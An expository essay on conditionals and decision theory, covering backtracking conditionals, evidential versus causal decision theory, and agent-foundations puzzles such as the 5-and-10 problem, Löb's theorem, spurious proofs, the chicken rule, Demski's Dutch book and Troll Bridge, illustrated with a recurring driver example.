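The inference can be of several kinds. In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An inductive inference relies on statistical information, and an abductive one is an inference to the best explanation. Jack's inference is deductive because the cards, the rules of poker and the supposition that Pete calls together entail that Pete loses. Zack needs an abductive step. He infers that Pete has the winning hand, since that would best explain a call, and then deduces that Pete wins.

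According to Krzyżanowska, conditionals that depend significantly on explanatory reasoning are useless for deciding what to do. Someone deciding whether to do something wants to know what it would bring about, and she can't learn that from an explanation of why she did it. The clearest example is Charlie, who can't afford to join his friends at an expensive hotel. One of them sees him at a car dealer's and says that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he can afford the hotel too. Being rich would be the best explanation of the purchase, but the purchase won't make Charlie rich. "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000" has the same antecedent but is useful, because it follows from the price list.

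The account applies easily to the airport version. The neighbour's best explanation for her taking the highway is an early departure, so the prediction is useless to her. The colleague's prediction needs no such explanation. DeRose gives the same verdicts, and the two accounts will usually agree, because what explains an action usually comes before it. Krzyżanowska admits that she leaves open exactly how a useless conditional depends on explanatory reasoning.

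Both accounts have trouble with the original form of Egan's psychopath button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan thinks Paul clearly shouldn't press. The natural reason is "if I press, I will die", which Paul reaches by reasoning back from pressing to being a psychopath. Being a psychopath is also the best explanation of his pressing. *Discussion* uses the case against DeRose, and it seems to count equally against Krzyżanowska. The objection isn't decisive, because Bonanno and others don't share Egan's intuition.

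*Discussion* also gives another explanation of the problem with Zack's conditional. Zack doesn't have to reason backwards if he knows that Pete's method is to find out the cards and call only with the better hand. But his conditional is acceptable only while Pete uses that method. If Pete reasoned "if I call, I will win, so I should call", he would no longer be using it, and there would be no reason to believe that he would win. On this view, a conditional is useless in a deliberation if we can accept it only when the deliberation doesn't depend on it.

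This fits the driver very well. The neighbour can rely on the driver's habit only while the driver decides by the clock, not by the neighbour's prediction. It fits Sophie less well. In DeRose's story, choosing the seminary remains strong evidence of the gene even after she has heard about the connection. So her conditional seems to stay acceptable when she uses it, but it is still a bad reason to avoid the seminary.

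### Would counterfactuals be safer?

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that a rational agent asks what would happen if she performed each act. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, agrees that causation is best understood in subjunctive terms, and objects that EDT has agents pursue good news at the expense of good results. For both, the driver's question is whether she would make her flight if she took the highway, and she wouldn't, because she left late.

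They keep the departure time fixed because her choice of road makes no difference to it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives Gibbard and Harper's definition. A state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

that is, if S would hold either under both acts or under neither. "She left late" passes, since it would still be true whichever road she took.

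But the word "would" doesn't guarantee this reading. *Discussion* adapts an example from David Lewis. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so it seems that if Jim were to ask him for help, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. If he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. In a similar example from *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep got up at 8 and says "If I had got up at 6am I would have gone to bed at 10pm". The neighbour could equally say "if she were to take the highway, she would make it, because she would have to have left early". The paper answers that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate that their conditional doesn't work like this, which would rule out the neighbour's reasoning.

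DeRose reaches a similar result differently. He holds that a speaker can't properly use the "were to" form when the grounds backtrack, so the neighbour should say only "if she takes the highway, she will make it". Using the "were to" form then signals that the conditional is fit for deliberation. Replying to criticism from David Barnett, DeRose (2012) adds that the two forms differ in literal content, in ways that affect how they function in deliberation.

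On all these views, a driver who knows she left late should take the local road, but the views differ on whether what the neighbour said was true. In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley (2022) count a conditional as true if the inference from antecedent to consequent is "safe", that is, if in the circumstances it would not lead from a true belief to a false one. Their example is a passenger who believes "if I pay extra, I will fly first class". When he doesn't pay, this is true because the laws of nature and local facts, such as the airline's prices and the free seats, don't depend on his paying. Today the inference from "she takes the highway" to "she makes it" isn't safe, because she left late.

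| View | The neighbour's "if she takes the highway, she will make it" | Why the driver shouldn't act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard | has no truth value | the counterfactual she needs is false |
| DeRose | fine for the neighbour to assert | it rests on backtracking |
| Krzyżanowska, in earlier joint work | true relative to what the neighbour knows | it depends on an explanation of her choice |
| Bonanno | true if she takes the local road, false if she takes the highway | it ignores the possibility that she left late and takes the highway |
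| Mellor and Bradley | false | the inference isn't safe today |

EDT uses the agent's own credences, so the poker case doesn't illustrate Joyce's complaint about EDT, contrary to Krzyżanowska's view. Pete knows both hands, so his credence in winning if he calls is close to 0, and he should fold according to EDT. Charlie knows his bank balance, so buying a Maserati wouldn't be evidence to him that he is rich. The driver knows she left late, so her credence in making the flight given that she takes the highway is about 0, whatever the neighbour's is.

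The choice itself is in dispute only when she lacks this information. Suppose her clock has stopped and nothing tells her when she left. She leaves early on 30 per cent of mornings. Suppose also that, even without a clock, she somehow ends up on the highway on 98 per cent of early mornings and only 2 per cent of late ones. Her credence that she left early, given that she takes the highway, is then

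(0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95

EDT therefore values the highway at about 9.5 and the local road at 5. Gibbard, Harper and Joyce would keep the driver's chance of having left early at 0.3 whichever road she takes, which makes the highway worth 3, so she should take the local road. DeRose and Krzyżanowska have to agree, because although her own evidence now supports "If I take the highway, I will probably make it" well, the conditional still backtracks from her choice to her departure time and depends on explaining that choice.

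## How can an agent argue itself out of the better option?

Most of the drivers so far would have chosen well if they had used one more fact about the road or the clock. But an agent can know exactly what each option is worth, make no logical mistake, and still take the worse one. The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, so it should take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a simple program that takes the $5 because it has correctly proved "if I take the $10, I get $0".

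The problem came out of work on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which is closely related to functional decision theory. UDT rates a choice by supposing that the agent's algorithm makes that choice, and several researchers tried to turn this idea into a precise program. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, one of these researchers, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such programs could go wrong in this way.

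### An agent that acts on proofs

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent is a short computer program, A, and its surroundings are another, U (for "universe"). U runs A and gives a payoff of 10 if A takes 10 and 5 if A takes 5. A has the full text of both programs.

A spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If A takes 5, the payoff is x, and if A takes 10, the payoff is y."

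The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can also express facts about programs. Each "if" is therefore a material conditional.

This design looks cautious because the agent gives up the $10 only if it can prove that the $5 is better, and you would expect no such proof to exist.

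### Löb's theorem

A sentence is provable in PA if some series of permitted steps leads from the axioms to it. PA can express facts about its own proofs, so for any sentence P it has another sentence, written □P, that means "P is provable in PA".

If PA's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true whatever P is. It would be natural to expect PA to prove all these sentences. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it proves P itself. In symbols:

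□(□P → P) → □P

According to an article in Inference, Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable". PA proves "if H is provable, then H", because that is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

The proof of the theorem uses a similar sentence. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If PA proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and from those two it proves P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and then P is true by the supposition. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. PA therefore proves L, and so it proves P.

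Most of this also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the theorem's conditions and become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences about what it knows or believes. It proposes replacement logics that avoid the theorem.

### The argument line by line

Let S be the sentence "if A takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if A takes 10, the payoff is 0".

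1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then A, given enough time, finds a proof of S.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes the $5.
4. U pays what A takes, so the payoff is 5 and the first half of S is true.
5. A doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
6. So if S is provable, S is true.
7. The reasoning up to this point uses only the text of the two programs, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
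8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
9. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and say it "sounds circular, but sadly, is logically correct". PA also proves "if A takes 10, the payoff is 10", which follows directly from the text of U. The two conditionals about the $10 are consistent, because together they imply only that A doesn't take it, which is true. So thinking for longer won't help the agent, because it has no false belief to discover.

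The driver can go wrong in the same way. Suppose she knows that the highway is clear, and plans to take it unless she can prove that the local road is better. Her version of S is "if I take the local road, I will arrive just in time, and if I take the highway, I will miss the flight". If she had a proof of S, she would take the local road and arrive just in time, and the conditional about the highway would be true because she didn't take the highway. She can work this out about herself, so she can prove that S is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem she can then prove S, and she takes the local road. She can also prove "if I take the highway, I will arrive early", but her plan doesn't have her look for that proof.

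The driver in the earlier case of a spurious counterfactual was certain from the start that she would take the local road, whereas this driver becomes certain only through reasoning. Bonanno's condition that a deliberating agent must treat every option as one she might take would rule this out, but a program that accepts whatever it proves has no way to meet that condition.

### What the argument assumes

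A must be able to reason about its own code. If it knew only the text of U, it could prove that each bill pays its face value, but it couldn't prove that it would act on a proof of S.

The failure also requires a long enough search. If A stops before it finds a proof of S, it takes the $10 by default, so in this case a more powerful agent does worse. A time limit complicates the logic slightly, because the usual form of Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, and A may not have time to check them all. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length solves this problem.

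The most questionable assumption is that nothing else A proves will stop it from acting on S. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that an agent can't establish this. If the agent acts on whichever comparison it proves first, it has to show that it will find a proof of S before any proof of a contrary sentence, such as "if A takes 5, the payoff is 0, and if A takes 10, the payoff is 10". It could show this by proving that its system never proves contrary things, but a system like PA can't prove its own consistency. If the agent instead ignores every proof except a proof of S, the argument works, but the agent was "doomed" by its design, so its choice isn't surprising.

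Demski and Garrabrant's agent is close to the one the post calls doomed. It acts on any proof that favours the $5 and ignores proofs that favour the $10, and they admit that they "slightly cheated". This lopsidedness is also why A can't use Löb's theorem to argue itself into taking the $10. A would have to prove that it will never find a proof in favour of the $5, which would again require proving that PA is consistent.

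The problem survives this objection because a more even-handed agent still has to search for proofs in some order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple case, since the proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. But Slepnev imagines that U performs a long and complicated calculation before paying the $10. An honest proof about the $10 has to follow that calculation, whereas a spurious one needs only the fact that A won't take the $10, so it may now be shorter. In the driver's case, finding her arrival time by highway might mean simulating the traffic at every junction, which the spurious proof doesn't require. Slepnev also shows that checking proofs for errors doesn't prevent the mistake, because an agent that accepts any valid proof from a separate proof-finding program will take the $5 if that program supplies the spurious one.

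In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyzes an agent that knows the order of its own search. For each option, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves would follow. This is either the true payoff or the one at the top of the list. If PA proves that the agent won't take the option, every payoff follows vacuously, so the agent records the top one.

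Suppose the driver's list for the highway starts with 0 and her list for the local road starts with 5. If PA proved that she won't take the highway, she would record 0 for the highway and 5 for the local road, and so she wouldn't take the highway. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that she won't take the highway, and she takes the local road. If her list for the highway started with 10 instead, she would record 10 whatever PA proved about her, and would take the highway. The only difference between the two cases is the order in which she checks the payoffs.

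### Playing chicken

The spurious conditional about the highway depends on a proof that the driver won't take it. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to prevent such proofs: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, also from 2011, Slepnev built the rule into a complete agent, which works as follows:

1. If PA proves that you don't take some option, take that option at once.
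2. Otherwise, for each option, find a payoff that PA proves would follow if you took it.
3. Take the option with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev calls the first step playing "chicken with the universe". The agent uses a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, to find out whether a sentence has a proof. Nobody could build such a device, but the model is meant to define a good choice, not to give a practical way of finding one.

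If PA proved that the driver doesn't take the highway, the chicken rule would make her take it, and PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA's axioms are true, so PA has no such proof for either road. She never has to do anything perverse, because having the rule is enough to prevent these proofs.

Suppose PA proved "if she takes the highway, the payoff is 0". PA also proves, from the text of U, that if she takes the highway, the payoff is 10. Together, those two conditionals would prove that she doesn't take the highway, and PA has no proof of that. So the only payoffs she can find are the real ones, 10 and 5, and she takes the highway. Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that the agent takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the boxes by running the agent's program.

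Someone who trusts PA can follow this argument and predict her route, but PA can't prove which route she will take, even though her program is deterministic. The rule protects her through this unprovability, which also makes people uneasy about the rule. Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and isn't sure that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

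Garrabrant raises a more technical difficulty in the comments on *Decision theory*, a 2018 post with Demski that shares its title with Salamon's. The rule was designed for agents that draw every consequence of what they prove. A real theorem prover might never prove "I take 5", which would trigger the rule, but might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which wouldn't. It could then use that sentence to complete the spurious argument.

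### Choosing the proof with the highest payoff

The other repair needs no special rule. Demski and Garrabrant's agent acts on any proof that the $5 is better, even one with a payoff of only 5. It could instead look for the best payoff it can prove for any option. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes such a procedure. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, starting with the best, it checks each option in turn for a PA proof that taking the option leads to that outcome. It takes the first option for which it finds a proof.

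The driver therefore starts by looking for a way to get 10. If she considers the highway first, she finds a proof straight away and takes the highway. If she considers the local road first, she asks whether PA proves "if I take the local road, the payoff is 10". Since the local road is worth 5, PA could prove this only if it proved that she doesn't take that road. But she would then act on the proof and take the local road, so PA would have proved something false. There is no such proof, and she moves on to the highway. In either case she stops before she looks for ways to get 0, so "If I take the highway, I will miss the flight" cannot mislead her.

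Some spurious proofs can remain, but they are harmless. When the driver considers the highway first, PA can prove that she takes it, and therefore that she doesn't take the local road. The conditional "if I take the local road, the payoff is 10" is then vacuously true and provable. But by then she has already chosen the highway, which does pay 10.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument, which they credit to Benson-Tilsen, that spurious proofs of this kind can exist only if the agent gets the best outcome on the list. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some option. PA then also proves that this option leads to the best outcome, so the agent stops at that outcome. The agent can't take this option, since PA would then have proved something false, so it takes another option for which PA proves the best outcome. Because the agent does take that other option, the conditional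 about it isn't vacuous, and the agent gets the best outcome.

This is closely related to playing chicken. Suppose the agent puts an imaginary payoff, higher than any real one, at the top of its list. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some option, the agent would have to take an option that actually delivered the imaginary payoff, which is impossible. So PA doesn't prove this about any option, just as under the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for agents that know their search order, starting every list with the highest possible payoff (or an imaginary one above it) is the only way to guarantee the best result in every problem. The driver whose list for the highway happened to start with 10 was lucky, because the same lists could lead her to a worse option on other roads.

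The guarantee covers only an agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask the same procedure to advise a different program, which has the options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. PA easily proves that the program doesn't pick Med, so it also proves "if it picks Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The advice doesn't affect the program, so recommending Med doesn't contradict the proof that the program doesn't pick it. A friend who reasoned this way about the driver's habits could recommend any road she never uses.

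The agent considers what would follow if its own program gave a different output. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the theorem that an agent does "best" is instead about whether another agent in its place would have done better.

The procedure also depends on proving a payoff for each option. At the random gate, where a device picks the driver's lane, PA proves no particular payoff for the highway, so the agent would pass over the highway however good the odds were. Demski considers choosing the highest provable payoff "a pretty good tool" for agents that rely on proofs, though it fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

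### Would a well-designed agent reason like this?

Many readers think the 5-and-10 problem affects only badly written programs. In the comments on *Decision theory*, Konstantin Surkov points out that people reason about their own actions and still easily take the $10. Another commenter, Ian Televan, denies that the program fails at all, because it was never told to maximise anything, only to take the $5 if it found a certain kind of proof, which it did.

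Demski agrees that the program follows its instructions, but replies that an agent's design should lead it to do well, and this one takes 5 when it could have 10. Someone who hadn't heard of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident, and Demski says that researchers once seriously proposed something like it. This is a fair answer to Televan, but it concedes a good deal to the sceptics, because a designer who knows about spurious proofs can use one of the repairs. A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* goes further, saying that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable" and that one usually has to alter an algorithm to produce it.

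Demski replies to Surkov with an example. Suppose you know that you will take the $10, and ask yourself what would happen if you took the $5. If you think only about the money, the answer is easy. If you also think about yourself, you may reach an absurd conclusion, such as that you would have to be blind. This does no harm, because the absurd conclusion is about the option you are right to reject. The formal agent also reaches an absurd conclusion about the option it rejects, but that option is the $10, so it takes the $5. Demski finds it hard to imagine a person getting stuck like this, but easy to write a formal reasoner that does.

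So people are doing something that the program isn't. Televan suggests that when people imagine an option they won't take, they are "selectively blind" to the facts about themselves that rule it out. Demski accepts this and says the difficulty is to define the right kind of blindness. That difficulty is the point of the example for Demski and Garrabrant, who think it reveals a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They aren't worried that future machines will be paralysed by working out their own actions.

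One simple kind of blindness would be to ignore the agent's own code. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* notes that the useful conditionals in Slepnev's proof follow from the text of U alone, and suggests that this might be enough to make a conditional "serious" rather than "silly". For the driver, this test would accept "if I take the highway, I will arrive early", which follows from the state of the road, and reject "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight", which follows only from facts about her. This is very close to requiring a backed conditional. The same commenter also proposes calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its antecedent or prove its consequent. Slepnev replies that tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this second test.

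An agent can solve the 5-and-10 problem by ignoring its own code. Demski agrees, but wants a theory for agents that aren't told where they end and the rest of the world begins. Slepnev similarly points out that the agent may not receive U already divided into A and everything else, and may have to find the copies of itself. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a program that looks nothing like the agent's but always gives the same output. To discover that taking one box goes with a full box, the agent has to compare that program with its own, which it can't do if it ignores its own code.

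## Does conditional probability remove the problem?

In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 makes "if I take the $10, I get $0" true. EDT uses the probability of C given A, written P(C | A), rather than the truth of "if A, then C". An agent that becomes more confident it won't take the $10 has no reason to raise its probability of getting $0 given that it takes the $10.

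This helps the driver a good deal. She was nearly certain of both "highway → miss" and "highway → early", but her conditional credences in those two outcomes must add up to 1. These credences also stay the same if her chance of taking the highway falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, provided she still thinks her route and the traffic are independent.

But P(C | A) is the ratio P(C and A)/P(A), so it depends on how she would come to be on the highway. If she rarely goes there, she may usually have a strange reason when she does. If she is certain that she won't go there, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

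### Choices she rarely makes

Suppose the highway is clear, but the driver hardly ever uses it on purpose. More often, a steering fault pulls her car onto the slip road, the car breaks down, and she misses her flight.

| How she gets onto the highway | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Steering fault | 0.009 | 0 |
| On purpose | 0.001 | 10 |

The expected utility of the highway, given that she is on it, is

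(0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × 10) / (0.009 + 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01 = 1

The local road is worth 5, so EDT favours it, although taking the highway on purpose would bring her 10. The probabilities are all correct. A friend who heard only that she was on the highway would be right to expect a bad morning.

A defender of EDT can reply that her option is to choose the highway, not to end up on it. Given that she chooses it, the expected utility is 10. This reply works if the fault affects only the steering, but a fault could also affect the choice. In the "cosmic ray problem", a robot has a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. It would almost never choose the right path unless a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, which would lower its utility by another 1,000. Given that it chooses the right path, its expected utility is therefore close to −1,010, though the path itself accounts for only −10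 of that.

The driver could instead explore, by letting a random device send her onto the highway with probability 0.09, regardless of the traffic or the state of her car. Those trips are worth 10, so the calculation becomes

(0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × 10 + 0.09 × 10) / (0.009 + 0.001 + 0.09) = 0.91 / 0.1 = 9.1

The road hasn't changed, but most of her highway trips are now ordinary ones. Any exploration probability above 0.008 would raise the highway's expected value above 5. But if the highway were jammed, the device would lower her expected value by 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 per morning.

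An agent that learns its probabilities from experience has a similar difficulty, because it never sees the payoffs of the actions it doesn't take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with a version of the 5-and-10 problem. The agent gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Nothing guarantees that this agent eventually learns to take the $10.

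### Choices with probability zero

If the driver is certain that she won't take the highway, P(A) is zero and the ratio is undefined. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the ratio was never a good definition of conditional probability. On his view, conditional probability is the basic notion, and the ratio formula is only a rule that holds when P(A) is above zero. For example, if a point is picked at random from the Earth's surface, the probability that it lies on the equator is zero, because a line has no area. But given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is clearly one half.

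Karl Popper and others worked out axioms for conditional probability as a basic notion. For any A that the agent regards as possible, her credences given A must behave like ordinary probabilities, with A itself getting 1. They must also obey a multiplication rule:

P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

These axioms give the driver a number for the highway but hardly restrict what it is. If x is her credence in missing the flight given that she takes the highway, the multiplication rule requires only that

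0 = 0 × x

which is true whatever x is. She can coherently value the highway at anything from 0 to 10.

The rule does connect her credences on the supposition that she takes the highway. If she gives a jam a probability of 0.1 on that supposition, and is sure that she would miss the flight in a jam and catch it otherwise, x must be 0.1. But the 0.1 for the jam has to come from what she knows about the traffic. Treating conditional probability as basic lets her use that knowledge when she is certain to stay on the local road, but doesn't require her to.

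The axioms help even less when she regards the antecedent as impossible. In Popper's system, everything has probability 1 given an impossibility, so she would be certain both of catching the flight and of missing it. A formal reasoner that has proved it won't take the $10, and treats whatever it has disproved as impossible, would likewise assign probability 1 to every outcome of taking the $10, which is the same problem that vacuous truth causes.

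### Demski's Dutch book

Even when P(A) is above zero, it isn't obvious that the driver should choose by conditional probability, since causal decision theorists use counterfactual expectations instead. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, because anyone for whom they differ is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one and that together lose her money whatever happens.

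The driver with the stopped clock, who has a 0.3 chance of having left early, is a good illustration. EDT valued the highway at about 9.5, counting her choice as evidence of an early start, and CDT valued it at 3. The probability that she left early and takes the highway is 0.294, and the probability that she left late and takes it is 0.014. Suppose she follows CDT and a bookmaker deals with her as follows:

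1. Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers a bet that applies only if she takes the highway. The bookmaker then pays her the value of her trip minus 3, so she wins 7 if she catches the flight and loses 3 if she misses it. The bet's expected value is 0.294 × 7 − 0.014 × 3 ≈ 2.0, so she happily buys it for 1.
2. While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.5. She now uses her causal expectations. If she takes the highway, the bet is worth 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0. If she takes the local road, the bet is off and is again worth 0. So she sells it.

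She loses 0.5 whichever road she takes. If the highway's CDT value had been above its conditional expectation, the bookmaker could have reversed the bet. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything she doesn't. An earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, notes that the possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action, so a disagreement about a very unlikely action can lead to only a very small loss.

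The argument needs several assumptions. The action must have a probability above zero, since otherwise the first bet is worthless. The bets must not change how likely she is to take each road. She must also price the first bet with her ordinary probabilities and the resale with her causal ones. Demski defends this last assumption by arguing that rational agents bet according to their beliefs, and that CDT changes the calculation only at the moment of choice.

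A causal decision theorist would probably reject the first of these. CDT favours the local road here, so a driver who knows she follows CDT can be certain she will take it, and wouldn't pay anything for a bet on the highway. Demski accepts that the argument then proves almost nothing, but replies that real agents are rarely certain of their own choices. He adds that CDT is meant to advise agents who might not follow it, and that its defenders rely on this when they use such agents in examples against EDT.

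One could also deny that the driver's choice is evidence about when she left. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz notes that some philosophers think deliberating agents should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past, much as Bonanno does. The driver's credence that she left early would then stay at 0.3 even given that she takes the highway. Both theories would value taking the highway at 3, so the bookmaker would have no difference between the values to exploit.

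She could also look ahead and refuse to buy the bet for 1 if she knows that she will sell it for 0.5. This saves her money, but she would still value the same bet in two ways without having learned anything in between, which is what Demski objects to. How bad that is depends on what consistency over time requires. Schwarz describes a case where CDT breaks one principle of consistency over time but not the most popular one, which is that if you may choose a plan at the start, you may continue it later.

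The steering fault causes a different problem for the bookmaker. CDT values choosing the highway at 10, and its conditional expectation is 1. A bet that pays 10 minus the value of her trip if she ends up on the highway is worth 0.009 × 10 = 0.09 to her. When she chooses the local road, the fault may put her on the highway anyway, so the bet is still worth about 0.09 and she has no reason to sell it at a loss. The argument therefore doesn't show that she should value the highway at 1, which would have been a bad result. It works best when she is unsure what she will choose and her choice settles where she goes.

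*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT loses money in expectation. It then extends this case to a Dutch book over time.

### Troll Bridge

Demski doesn't conclude that agents should simply follow EDT, because of a problem he describes in *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a river. It can use a bridge or wade, which is slower. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it and PA, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent.

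| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Wade through the stream | 0 | 0 |

Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains an earlier version without the troll, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. The driver has the same payoffs, so this version is like the driver's problem with the highway jammed only when PA is inconsistent.

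The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, the design that solved the 5-and-10 problem. Here, it leads to the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that wading pays 0, so it would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this too by tracing the agent's program. So PA is inconsistent.
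5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", that sentence is true.
7. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence.
8. The agent finds the proof and wades through the stream.

Demski doesn't blame this agent for wading. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up is odd, because it ought to be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

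### A version with probabilities

Demski shows that an EDT agent also refuses to cross, although an agent that weighs risks should do better. If such an agent thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth about 9.99998.

This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes and probability 1 to anything it proves. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. This is a form of the chicken rule, and it avoids the undefined ratio. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and wades if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

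Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses. The agent is certain that crossing yields −10 and wading yields 0, so it can't have chosen crossing for its higher expectation. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it never crosses.

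The agent's estimate of the risk doesn't affect this. Even if an explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001, the agent would still wade and lose the 10 it could have had.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", after a standard objection to EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a brain lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the agent in Troll Bridge doesn't cross because crossing is evidence that its reasoning has broken down.

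Some readers find the agent's reasoning sensible. If the agent would cross only after proving something that a consistent agent can't prove, then crossing does mean that it is inconsistent. Demski thinks this may excuse the agent that relies on proofs but not the one that weighs risks. He compares the agent that weighs risks to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger and a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. But she has no grounds for calling it a bad player's move until she has worked out what it leads to.

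Someone watching from the bank could reason as the agent does. If they knew its program and saw it step onto the bridge, they would be right to expect an explosion. But the observer's conditional rests on an explanation of why the agent crossed, like Zack's prediction about Pete's poker hand, and the agent can't use that conditional to decide whether to cross.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts a random crossing as a dumb one. Demski reports that an agent using a logical inductor might then cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid this. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses on purpose, gets 10, and keeps crossing.

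### Demski's way out

Giving up the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes instead that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations without being calculated from them.

Suppose the agent acts on its counterfactual expectations, which are 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. The argument against crossing begins by supposing that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing would then be −10, but its counterfactual expectation could still be 10. The agent would therefore cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Since the supposed proof no longer leads to an explosion, Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations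 then agree in reality and differ only under the false supposition that such a proof exists, so the bookmaker cannot exploit the agent.

This blocks the argument, but Demski admits that he hasn't built such an agent. It would need some reason to expect 10 from crossing, and some way for experience to make its two kinds of expectation agree. One of his ideas is to use a special kind of conditional bet, which is refunded if its condition turns out false. A proof of "if A, then C" wouldn't force the price of such a bet on C given A up to 1. This departs further from the ratio formula than Hájek's view does, because the price could differ from the ratio even when P(A) is above zero. In the comments, Demski concedes that it sounds like "a huge hack".

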